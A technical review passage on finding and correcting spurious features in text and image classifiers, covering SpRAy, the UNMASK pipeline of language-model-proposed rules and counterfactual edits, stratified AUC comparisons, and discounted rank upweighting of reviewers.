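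In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five image datasets. They knew the spurious feature in each, so they could check how many images in each inferred group belonged there. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four groups, for one version of each dataset:

| Images | Spurious feature | Accuracy of the inferred groups |
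|---|---|---|
| Synthetic squares | Brightness of the background | 82–100% |
| Tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 65–100% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63–97% |
| Smiling and unsmiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 20–99% |
| Blond and other hair | Gender | No usable groups |

SpRAy worked well when the spurious feature was simple, but poorly or not at all when it was complex. Only about 6 of the 30 images in the worst group belonged there. The experiments were difficult by design, with just ten images in the smallest groups of most datasets, so SpRAy might do better with more data.

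Errors in the groups can undo the benefit of a correction method. On the tissue samples, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 75.6 percent with the true groups, but lowered it to 38.6 percent with the inferred ones. On the smiling faces, however, the inferred groups did better than the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute this to unreliable model selection, since the validation data contained only two images from each minority group.

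The need for human judgement is a bigger obstacle when nobody knows the feature in advance. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know what to look for could have found the same groups. SpRAy also grouped some images by features they weren't looking for, such as a black bar across some tissue images and the background colour in some face images. These groupings were failures for the experiment, but they might be useful to an analyst searching for unknown shortcuts.

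Attributions are easier to interpret in text than in photographs because they belong to readable words and punctuation marks. If one cluster of reviews had high scores on "!!!", it would be an obvious candidate for a spurious feature. But formality and dialect would probably be as hard to find as gender was in the photographs, because they also depend on many details at once. Words also appear in different positions in different reviews, so an analyst would have to add up the scores for each word before comparing reviews.

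## Proposing features with language models and testing them by editing the text

A language model can read a batch of reviews and suggest features that nobody thought to count. Some suggestions will be wrong, and a correct one may describe the data without affecting the trained model, so each needs checking against both the data and the model. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates most of this work.

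### From suggestions to rules

UNMASK starts with 5,000 training texts, equally many for each label, and looks for features in five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five recurring patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a rule, meaning a line of Python code that is true or false of any text.
2. A program runs each rule on its batch. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the rule does what its description promises, and GPT-4o rewrites the rules that fail.
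3. UNMASK merges rules that have similar descriptions and are true of mostly the same texts.
4. It tests each rule against each label on 70 percent of the texts. A rule passes if the link is statistically significant and the odds ratio is at least 1.5, and it must pass again on the other 30 percent.
5. It ranks the remaining rules by the strength of the link, how many texts with the label they cover, and how often the label is right when the rule is true. It keeps the top ten.

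On MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and merging reduced them to 172. On CivilComments, merging reduced 1,695 patterns to 223. A full run on MultiNLI, including the edits described below, cost about ten dollars.

The rule "at least three exclamation marks", for example, would be `text.count("!") >= 3`. The rules are worth reading as well as their descriptions, because the two don't always match. One rule for film reviews is described as finding "favorite" in the context of a negation, but it only checks whether the letters "no" occur anywhere in the review, so the word "know" counts as a negation.

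Two of the steps need changes for text in natural groups. A random batch of 40 Amazon reviews would rarely contain more than two by the same person, so GPT-4o couldn't detect that someone ends every review with "!!!". Some batches should therefore each contain only one person's reviews. The fourth step should also split the data by reviewer, so that one prolific reviewer's habit can't pass both tests.

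### Screening and editing

UNMASK then checks whether a trained model uses each feature, starting with texts that have the feature but not the label it usually goes with. Suppose reviews with three or more exclamation marks tend to be positive. If a model misclassifies 20 percent of the negative reviews with these marks but only 5 percent of those without them, it may be relying on the marks. But the gap could also arise because negative reviews with exclamation marks are more often sarcastic, which makes them harder to classify. On MultiNLI and CivilComments, all ten features passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, so it didn't narrow the list.

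The stronger test uses *counterfactual edits*, rewrites that remove a feature from a text and leave its correct label unchanged. GPT-4o edits a text as little as possible to make the rule false. A program checks that the rule is now false, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being told which label to expect. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For $n$ accepted edits and a feature associated with label $y_k$, the average effect is

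$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( p(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x_j) \Big)$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the label. UNMASK confirms a feature if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1 percent level.

On MultiNLI, this confirmed nine of the ten features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten, with the average change in BERT's probability for the associated label:

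| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence much longer than the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
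| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The result for the last feature, which has the highest odds ratio, is inconclusive. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the models don't rely on it, which seems too strong. BERT's probability fell by almost as much as it did for negation, but there were only 27 pairs, too few to rule out chance. By their own calculation, a test of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 1 percent level would take roughly 120 pairs. Tests of other rare features of reviews will probably have the same problem.

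The literal rules can also miss rewordings of a feature. One MultiNLI sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. GPT-4o edited it to say that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The negation rule no longer matches because "cannot" isn't on its list, but the sentence still contains a negation. If BERT treats "cannot" like "no", edits like this will make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

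### Identity words and insults

Six of the ten rules for CivilComments contain identity words. They recover six of the benchmark's eight identities (all except male and female), even though UNMASK had no access to the identity labels. The other four rules detect insults, interjections, frequent use of "you", and racism and sexism as topics.

Edits confirmed all ten features for both models, and the effects were far larger than on MultiNLI. Removing identity words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. But when a comment has several of the listed features, GPT-4o removes them together, so an edit aimed at the word "Muslim" might also delete an insult. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on what the feature contributes. When they removed one feature at a time, every feature except interjections still passed for BERT.

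Insults had the largest effect, at 67 points, but words like "idiot" are hardly spurious in this task, because they help make a comment toxic. A person still has to decide which confirmed features a model shouldn't use.

UNMASK's rules can also be used to group examples by attribute and label. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of each model on groups of equal size, a method called deep feature reweighting. Worst-group accuracy for BERT rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, while average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 percent. For RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7 to 72.1 percent. Earlier work that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1 percent, and the best baseline built from word associations reached 68.2 percent with BERT.

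Finding the features seems to have contributed more to this gain than testing them, which added little. BERT reached 70.7 percent with all ten rules, and its result with only the nine that passed the stricter test differed by less than the variation between runs.

### Why no sentiment words were confirmed

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. UNMASK found ten features in each set, and nearly all were lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred in enough texts to test. None passed, and the average change in BERT's probability was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

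They consider this the right outcome, because sentiment words are what the task measures, and the test reassuringly didn't label them as shortcuts. But they also describe these words as correlations the model has learned to ignore, which doesn't follow. An edit that keeps a review positive has to leave some praise in it, so replacing "excellent" with "very good" may not change the prediction of a model that uses both. The test can't distinguish that model from one that ignores "excellent".

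Sentiment words predict the label so well that they filled all ten places in the lists, and a weaker stylistic feature such as exclamation marks would have had little chance of appearing. An analyst interested in style could exclude the sentiment words before ranking, or keep far more than ten rules.

### Surface features in preference data

The same search works on pairs of chatbot replies where one reply is marked as better. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to RewardBench2, a benchmark for models that score such replies, and searched each of its six subsets separately. They didn't test any models, so the results describe only the data.

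| Subset | Feature of the reply | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | The phrase "step by step" | Chosen | 3.75 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |
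| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

Formatting counts in favour of a reply in the Factuality subset and against it in Focus, so a model that learned to favour formatted replies in general would do well on the first and badly on the second. Pooling the subsets could have hidden both links, which is a good reason to run the search separately for large natural groups, such as product categories.

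Not all of these features are spurious. Apologies correlate with chosen replies in the Safety subset partly because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, and refusals tend to include an apology. The finding for precise instruction following is also ambiguous, because there may be no surface features to find, or GPT-4o may not have proposed the right ones.

### Rewriting a review in another style

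Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK can't detect features that no rule can express, such as style. A rule can express some aspects of style, such as exclamation marks, but not formality. Editing the text doesn't require a rule, so an analyst can ask a language model to rewrite a whole review in another register, such as formal instead of casual, and check whether the predicted rating changes.

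For example, "Broke after two days!!! Total junk" could become "The product failed after two days and is of poor quality." If the prediction rises from one star to two, the model may be using register. But "poor quality" is milder than "total junk", so the rewrite may have changed the opinion as well as the style.

Three checks help to separate the two explanations:

1. Ask one set of readers to guess the rating from the original and another set to guess it from the rewrite, without showing either set the true rating. Compare the two average guesses with each other, since people often miss the true rating by a star anyway. Do this separately for good and bad reviews, because a rewrite that tones down both praise and complaints may leave the overall average unchanged.
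2. Have the same language model rewrite each review in its original register. Any rewrite changes some words, and this measures how much the prediction moves for that reason alone. The further change in the formal version is the better estimate of the effect of register.
3. Read a random sample of the rewrites that passed the automatic checks, and count how many changed the opinion.

The second check follows *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) in comparing each edit with a placebo edit of the same kind. For example, swapping the background of a photograph should be compared with swapping it for another background of the same type.

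The third check matters because a few edits that change the correct label can make a model appear to use a shortcut. If a model doesn't use a feature, but 10 percent of the edits change the correct label and the model's probability drops by 80 points on each, the average drop would be 8 points, about as large as the measured effect of negation. A human reviewer examined 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted and found that the correct label was preserved in 49 of 50 on CivilComments and 45 of 50 on MultiNLI.

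The real error was probably smaller, because the five failures on MultiNLI were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on one set of edits that clearly changed BERT's. But with five failures in 50, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 20 percent, so a sample of 50 is too small when the measured effect is only a few points.

Bad edits can do more damage if a developer trains on them. Alavi simulated a simple linear classifier on 1,000 examples in which an untreated shortcut always agreed with the label. Accepting one edit that changed the relevant content but kept the old label reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every example exactly, restored some tolerance for such errors. Real reviews are messier than this simulation, so one bad edit is unlikely to be so harmful, but the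 result is a good reason to inspect edits before training on them.

Even perfect edits can make some predictions worse. In Alavi's model, the classifier adds a feature's weight if the feature points to the right label and subtracts it otherwise, and the prediction is correct if the total is positive. Suppose what a review says has weight 1, exclamation marks 1.5 and length 2. If only length points to the wrong label, the total is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 and the prediction is correct. Training on reviews with the exclamation marks edited out would remove the 1.5, leaving −1 and a wrong prediction. Alavi proves that accuracy in the worst group never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, but it can fall in other groups along the way.

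*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies which jokes, stories and papers people reward, and how much of that preference anyone can put into words. It excludes free rewriting from its checks because people can't verify that a rewrite preserved a quality they can't name. This objection is convincing for jokes, since a formal version may not be funny, but weaker for product reviews, where readers can usually tell whether a complaint is still there.

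Spangher and colleagues do allow narrower changes, such as deleting signatures and automatic notices. They also retranscribed a set of comedy sketches with a single speech recognition system, because the original transcripts came from different sources. This made it harder for a classifier to tell aired sketches from cut ones by differences in transcription. Retranscribing would also suit interviews in which transcription errors may reveal the label.

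### A benchmark with planted styles

Researchers can also use rewriting to plant a style shortcut and see whether models learn it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* with Yelp reviews and with short comments labelled by emotion. Llama2-70b rewrote each text in a formal or casual register. In a second version, it imitated Shakespeare or Hemingway.

In the strongest setting, the chance that a Yelp review was formal rose from 0 percent for one star to 25, 50, 75 and finally 100 percent for five stars. The ordinary test reviews followed the same pattern, and a second test set reversed it. For comparison, the benchmark also includes a version with a much simpler shortcut, the word "honestly". The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent:

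| Texts | Planted feature | Ordinary test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Formal or casual | 60.8 | 41.5 |
| Yelp | Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4 | 33.3 |
| Yelp | "Honestly" | 63.4 | 36.4 |
| Emotions | Formal or casual | 89.1 | 30.2 |
| Emotions | Shakespeare or Hemingway | 73.7 | 18.7 |
| Emotions | "Honestly" | 91.4 | 20.3 |

If all five ratings are equally common, a model that used only the register and always guessed one star or five would score 40 percent on the ordinary Yelp test and zero on the reversed one. BERT scored 41.5 percent on the reversed test, which shows that it used what the reviews said. But its drop of 19 points suggests that it also learned the register, which no single word defines.

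Some of the drop could come from the rewriting changing more than the style. In one of the paper's examples, the casual version of a complaint about a flat beer also calls it "flabby" and "sticky", which the original as printed does not. If formal rewrites soften complaints, a formal one-star review will be hard to classify even for a model that ignores style. Such reviews appear only in the reversed test. One could measure how much of the drop comes from the rewriting by training another model on reviews whose style was assigned at random and running it on both tests.

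Zhou, Tang and colleagues also tested newer and larger models (Llama2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama3 with 8 billion) and three methods designed to resist spurious correlations. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, the special methods sometimes did better than the Llama models, and no model or method resisted every type of shortcut. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. The planted link is also unusually strong, because every five-star review is formal and no one-star review is.

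### Comparing predictive power pooled and within strata

As an alternative to rewriting the texts, Spangher and colleagues change which texts they compare. They measure a feature's predictive power by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. They compute AUC on all the texts and again within *strata*, subsets of texts that share some suspected property. If the feature predicts well overall but not within the strata, the property probably explains its overall success.

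To check that this works, they planted a feature in jokes labelled by whether readers had upvoted them. They added a footnote mark to 55 percent of the popular jokes and 15 percent of the unpopular ones, then had a language model score the jokes on several criteria. One criterion was "typographic closure after the punchline", which describes the mark as if it were a matter of craft.

| Feature | AUC, all texts | AUC within strata |
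|---|---|---|
| Footnote mark, under its disguise | .70 | .50 |
| Era of the joke, after resampling | .75 | .53 |
| Genuine criterion: the joke has a clear reveal | .59 | .59 |
| Genuine criterion: the point is quotable | .62 | .63 |

The result for the footnote mark was guaranteed, because the strata were jokes with the mark and jokes without it, and a criterion that detects only the mark can't distinguish between jokes within either stratum. The planted case shows that the calculation can expose a disguised feature, and the two genuine criteria show that it doesn't necessarily penalise others, but neither shows that the method finds features nobody suspects.

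The rest of the audit supports this caution. Spangher and colleagues had already classed 68 criteria as irrelevant to a joke's quality. The statistical tests flagged only six of them, and a language model caught the others by judging whether each criterion concerned the joke's quality.

The comparison is more useful when the strata are natural groups, because the analyst doesn't have to suspect a feature first. Spangher and colleagues describe such a test, which shuffles labels within and across groups, but haven't run it on their tasks. Their data on American rulemaking include a similar result. Government agencies collect public comments on each proposed rule in a docket, and the task was to predict whether a comment would lead to a change in the rule. A model reached an AUC of .893 when comments from the same docket could appear in both training and test data, but .602 on new dockets.

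Within a single docket, predictions were no better than chance, at .498. In 63 percent of the dockets with more than one comment, every comment had the same outcome. The model could therefore predict outcomes well by recognising which rule a comment was about, much as a model can predict ratings by recognising the reviewer.

### Running the comparison within reviewers

Reviewers can serve as strata in the same way. Let $m_i$ be the number of pairs that consist of one positive and one negative review by reviewer $i$, and let $\text{AUC}_i$ be the share of those pairs that the feature puts in the right order. Then

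$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i m_i \,\text{AUC}_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Three of the earlier examples show what the comparison can reveal about exclamation marks:

| Reviewers | AUC, all reviews | AUC within reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, each using marks equally often in good and bad reviews | .60 | .50 |
| A and B, each using more marks when pleased | .71 | .65 |
| C and D, who differ only in their ratings | .75 | .83 |

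In the first row, the link is entirely between reviewers, so it disappears when we look within each reviewer. In the second row, the link is partly within reviewers, so some of it remains. Spangher and colleagues flag a feature when its AUC falls by more than .08, so they would miss this case.

In the third row, the AUC doesn't fall for C and D, but the comparison can't show whether the link would hold for F, who uses the marks in nearly every review and is rarely pleased. To find out, the analyst has to look at how $\text{AUC}_i$ varies from one reviewer to the next.

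The feature doesn't need to be a yes-or-no rule. Any score that can rank reviews will do, including a formality score or the prediction of a model that sees only punctuation. This makes the comparison suitable for the kinds of style that UNMASK misses. In practice, it takes five steps:

1. Choose the score. If it comes from a trained model, compute it on reviewers who weren't in that model's training data.
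2. Set aside reviewers whose reviews all have the same label, since they provide no pairs. Report how many there are.
3. Compute both AUCs on the remaining reviews.
4. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random sample of reviewers, keeping all of each person's reviews together, and recomputing both figures.
5. As when comparing effects across reviewers, repeat the calculation for a few clearly genuine words, such as "excellent", as a reference.

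The second step keeps the comparison fair. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) compares the two kinds of AUC on clusters of breast tissue samples. Every cluster contained at least two of the classes to be predicted, so all the matched cases counted in both AUCs. In reviews, however, some customers give only five stars. If they stayed in the overall AUC, the two AUCs would describe different sets of customers.

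The last step is necessary because even a genuine feature can have a lower AUC within reviewers. For example, a reviewer who gives only four and five stars writes reviews that are hard to tell apart.

Small groups make each reviewer's AUC imprecise, but the average over many reviewers is still precise. With 75 reviews split evenly between positive and negative, chance typically moves one reviewer's AUC by about .07. For the average over the 1,334 reviewers in the Amazon test set, the error is only about .002.

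### Choosing strata in dialogue

In dialogue, the right stratum depends on what the label describes. If each turn has its own label, as in recordings of actors expressing emotions, the analyst can compare turns by the same speaker. A feature such as loudness should then rank an actor's angry turns above that actor's calm ones.

When each person has only one label, as in the depression interviews, strata have to come from something that several people share, such as the interviewer, the clinic or the recording equipment. DAIC-WOZ has only one interviewer, Ellie, so an analyst could instead group participants by whether they reported a past diagnosis, then check whether Ellie's prompts still predict depression within each group.

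If data on votes between chatbots identify the voters, it makes sense to stratify by voter. Weighting voters equally, rather than by how many pairs each one judged, would show whether a preference for long replies comes mainly from a few very active users.

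## Training and choosing a model when the feature has not been found

A search for spurious features may find none, perhaps because every candidate fails the tests or because there are too few reviews to test them properly. The developer still needs a model that works for new customers, and has only the groups to work with. For this situation, Liu and colleagues propose a way to weight reviewers during training and a score for choosing between trained models. Neither requires anyone to name a feature, even in the validation data, which is an advantage over group-conditional DRO.

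### Weighting reviewers by rank

The training method, *Discounted Rank Upweighting* (DRU), begins with standard training for one epoch, which is a single pass through the training data. It then repeats three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on each training reviewer, and rank the reviewers from worst to best. The worst has rank 0.
2. Give each reviewer a weight that depends on this rank.
3. Train for another epoch with these weights.

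The weight of the reviewer at rank $r$ is

$$w_r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\log_2(C+2)}{\log_2(r+2)} & \text{if } r \le C \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } r > C \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a cutoff that the developer chooses (it has nothing to do with reviewer C). With $C = 10$, the weights are:

| Rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.58 | 2.26 | 1.79 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 |

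The weight depends on a reviewer's rank, not on how badly the model does on their reviews, so a reviewer who writes cryptic reviews can never get more than 3.58 times the normal weight. In group DRO, a group's weight grows exponentially with its loss, so one such reviewer could dominate training.

DRU has four versions, based on two choices. The first is whether the rank is a position in the list or a percentile. With 1,252 reviewers, a cutoff of 10 covers 11 people by position but roughly 125 by percentile. The second is whether the weight applies to all of a reviewer's reviews or only to those that the model got wrong in the previous epoch.

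The second choice matters in the earlier example of reviewers C and D, where no weighting of the two people could reduce the 50-point gap between reviews with many exclamation marks and reviews with few. But if only the 50 reviews by each person that contradict the shortcut get weights of 3.58 and 2.26, the gap falls to about 3 points. In a real dataset the effect would be much smaller, because most reviewers get a weight close to 1. This version also gives extra weight to mistaken ratings.

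### A score for choosing between models

Developers usually train several models with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. If they choose by worst-reviewer accuracy, the choice depends on one person's reviews. This measure also produces ties, because with 75 reviews per person, accuracy can only change in steps of 1.3 percentage points. Among 16 candidate models that Liu and colleagues compared, 6 had the same worst-reviewer accuracy as another candidate, and 7 had the same 10th-percentile accuracy as another.

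Their alternative comes from research on search engines, where *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) gives the most weight to results at the top of the page. Here the worst reviewers take the place of the top results. If $\ell_{(i)}$ is the loss on the $i$-th worst reviewer, the score over the worst $k$ reviewers is

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\ell_{(i)}}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and lower is better. Suppose two models each misclassify 88 percent of the reviews by their worst reviewer. The first misclassifies 80 and 76 percent for the next two people, and the second misclassifies 72 and 68 percent. Using these error rates as the loss, the first model's score is $0.88 + 0.63 \cdot 0.80 + 0.5 \cdot 0.76 = 1.76$, and the second's is 1.67. The two models tie on the worst reviewer, but the score favours the second.

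Another version of the score uses percentiles instead of individual reviewers, because the weights flatten out quickly in a long list. To test these scores, Liu and colleagues ranked the 16 models by each score on one set of new reviewers, then by worst-reviewer accuracy on another set. The table shows the distance between the two rankings, which would be 0 for identical rankings and typically about 26 for random ones.

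| Score used on the validation reviewers | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst reviewer | 27.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Average | 27.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| 10th percentile | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| DCG, percentiles 0 to 10 | 20.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| DCG, percentiles 0 to 50 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |

On Amazon, choosing a model by its worst reviewer was no better than choosing at random. DCG did best on all three datasets, but its lead is small on IMDB and Yelp. The best Amazon figure corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.4, which could be chance with 16 models. The target is also noisy, because the final ranking depends on the accuracy of one test reviewer per model. The evidence that DCG breaks ties is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it picks better models.

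### Results on new reviewers

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict star ratings. The training sets contained reviews by 1,252 people on Amazon, 666 on IMDB and 500 on Yelp, and the test reviews were all by other people. The table shows the average accuracy and the accuracy on the worst reviewer, in percent:

| Method | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
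|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.9 / 12.0 | 63.2 / 15.0 | 63.0 / 18.0 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 / 8.0 | 61.0 / 10.8 | 59.2 / 27.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.6 / 9.3 | 62.5 / 10.0 | 61.7 / 19.0 |
| Extra weight for the worst reviewer's errors only | 70.2 / 17.3 | 63.3 / 17.5 | 62.7 / 25.0 |
| DRU by percentile, errors only | 70.1 / 18.7 | 62.0 / 25.0 | 62.5 / 21.0 |
| DRU by position, errors only | 71.5 / 14.7 | 62.4 / 15.0 | 62.1 / 27.0 |
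| DRU by percentile, all reviews | 70.2 / 17.3 | 64.1 / 20.0 | 62.6 / 23.0 |

On Amazon, the best version of DRU raised worst-reviewer accuracy from 12.0 to 18.7 percent, while group DRO lowered it to 8.0 percent. On Yelp, a different version of DRU tied with group DRO at 27.0 percent, but its average accuracy was nearly three points higher. These results are encouraging for DRU, but picking the best of four versions after seeing the test results makes any method look better than it is.

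The Amazon gain is also small when counted in reviews. The model classified 14 of the worst reviewer's 75 reviews correctly instead of 9, and the worst reviewer may not be the same person in both cases. The simpler method that gives extra weight only to the worst reviewer's errors got 13 right. On the validation set, which contains another 1,334 new reviewers, the best version of DRU raised worst-reviewer accuracy from 5.3 to 6.7 percent, a difference of one review. A method that gave every misclassified review the same extra weight reached 8.0 percent.

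The standard deviation of accuracy across the Amazon test reviewers is more informative because it uses all of them. Calculated from the statistics that Liu and colleagues report, it is about 14.4 points for standard training, 15.6 for group DRO and 13.2 for the best version of DRU. So DRU seems to make accuracy slightly more even. But its average accuracy was 1.8 points lower and its 10th percentile was the same 53.3 percent, which means that much of the reduction in spread came from lower accuracy on reviewers for whom the model had worked well.

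The version that weights all of a person's reviews seems a more sensible default if the 10th percentile matters most. It raised the 10th percentile from 53.3 to 54.7 percent on Amazon, from 52.0 to 53.0 on Yelp and from 42.9 to 45.8 on IMDB, although the gains on Amazon and Yelp again amount to one review per person. Liu and colleagues suggest that the 10th percentile may be a more reasonable target than the worst reviewer because real data can include fake reviews and other noise.

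### How much of the variation is chance

If a model has the same true accuracy $p$ on everyone and each person has $n$ reviews, chance moves a person's measured accuracy by a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72 \cdot 0.28}{75}} \approx 0.052$$

for Amazon. In a bell curve, 10 percent of values lie more than 1.28 standard errors below the average. The 10th percentile would therefore be about $72 - 1.28 \cdot 5.2 \approx 65$ percent, close to the 65.4 percent that Koh and colleagues calculated. The lowest of 1,334 values typically lies about 3.3 standard errors below the average, which gives about 55 percent.

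The same calculation works for the other datasets. The table compares what chance alone would produce with the results of standard training:

| Dataset | Test reviews per person | 10th percentile, chance alone | 10th percentile, observed | Worst reviewer, chance alone | Worst reviewer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75 | 65 | 53.3 | 55 | 12.0 |
| Yelp | 100 | 57 | 52.0 | 48 | 18.0 |
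| IMDB | at least 25 | 51 | 42.9 | 33 | 15.0 |

The IMDB calculation assumes 25 reviews per person. Most people in that dataset have more, so the calculation overstates the effect of chance. Every observed figure is still well below what chance would produce, which means the models work better for some people than for others, whatever the cause.

The spread of 14.4 points on Amazon combines a chance part of 5.2 points with a real part of about 13.4 points, since variances add ($5.2^2 + 13.4^2 \approx 14.4^2$). Without the chance part, the 10th percentile would be about 54.7 percent instead of 53.3, so small groups distort this measure only slightly here. The worst-reviewer figure is much less reliable, because chance alone moves one person's accuracy by about four points when accuracy is this low.

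The problem gets worse if some groups are tiny. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) tests models on wildlife photographs grouped by camera location, and a few locations have only a handful of images. It calls the worst-location score extremely brittle because one mistake can decide it, so it reports an average over locations with at least 50 images. A similar minimum would make sense when the groups are reviewers, but the developer should report how many reviewers it leaves out.

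### Synthetic data with shared and group-specific signals

Liu and colleagues also tested DRU on the synthetic data mentioned earlier, in which all groups share one random signal and some also have one of four additional signals. Each example is two numbers, and the same rule, based on the sine of their sum, determines the label in every group, apart from some noise.

In the mildest of the four settings, 80 percent of groups had a group-specific signal in both training and testing, although some signals were more common in the test. In the most difficult one, only 20 percent of training groups had such a signal, compared with 80 percent of test groups, and the signals in the test never occurred in training. The table shows average and worst-group accuracy in percent:

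| Method | Mild change | New signals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.2 / 54.7 | 66.9 / 50.7 |
| Group DRO | 78.7 / 62.7 | 75.3 / 60.0 |
| DRU by percentile, errors only | 77.6 / 64.0 | 80.4 / 68.0 |

DRU did much better than standard training in both settings, and clearly better than group DRO when the signals were new. Surprisingly, average accuracy rose by 13.5 points in the harder setting. A network that had fully learned the rule would do well in every group, so the network with standard training must have learned it only partly. DRU seems to have helped the network learn the rule better, instead of just improving some groups at the expense of others.

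The experiment supports the idea that DRU can help with unfamiliar kinds of input, such as a new customer who writes about unusual products. It isn't evidence about spurious features, because the group-specific signals aren't spurious.

### Whether weighting removed a spurious feature

The results on real reviews don't show that DRU removed a spurious feature either. On IMDB and Yelp, the training and test reviewers come from different clusters. These clusters could differ in film genre, type of business, review length or writing style, and nobody checked which. A higher score on the test cluster could come from handling any of these differences better.

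Differences in how people use the star scale could also explain the results. Suppose one reviewer gives four stars where most people would give five, and the model usually predicts five. Training that gives more weight to reviewers whose ratings the model predicts poorly will probably give more weight to people with unusual rating habits, so the model may start to predict four stars more often. It would then do better on this reviewer and worse on typical ones, even if it relied on exclamation marks as much as before. The Amazon results fit this explanation, since worst-reviewer accuracy rose and average accuracy fell.

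A developer could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the two trained models. If weighting made the model predict fewer five-star ratings overall, a shift in rating habits is at least part of the explanation. If deleting exclamation marks changes both models' predictions by the same amount, DRU hasn't removed that shortcut. Both checks take little work once the models are trained, but the second requires a candidate feature, which the developer would still have to find.

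### Removing a feature can shift errors between groups

Even when a developer does find a spurious feature, removing it can make a model worse for some people. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain this with a small linear model. The label is twice the sum of three genuine features, and a spurious feature $s$ depends on the same three:

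$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and the other two features at zero, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. A model without $s$ gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and ignores the other features, because it has no information about them. A model with $s$ can fit the example with two smaller weights, 1 for $z_1$ and 1 for $s$. Training tends to prefer this solution, because the sum of the squared weights is 2 instead of 4. But $s$ also carries information about $z_2$ and $z_3$, so the two models make different predictions on new examples:

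| New example | Correct label | Without $s$ | With $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $z_2 = 1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only $z_3 = 1$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Removing $s$ therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps one whose members differ mainly in $z_3$. Khani and Liang prove that the effect can't be predicted from the relation between the spurious feature and the label alone, so collecting data in which the feature and the label are unrelated doesn't guarantee that removal will help.

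Their experiment on toxic comments had a similar result. They trained a simple classifier on 500 comments that each contained at least one of 17 identity words, then trained it again with those words hidden. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 89.0 percent, but accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on harmless comments containing it rose by 19 points.

Hiding the words also narrowed the differences in accuracy between identity words. The largest difference fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for harmless ones. Some of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss, because Khani and Liang found biased labels in the data, such as a toxic label for a comment that merely said a user was gay. A moderator who looked only at overall accuracy, which fell by 1.1 points, would miss these details.

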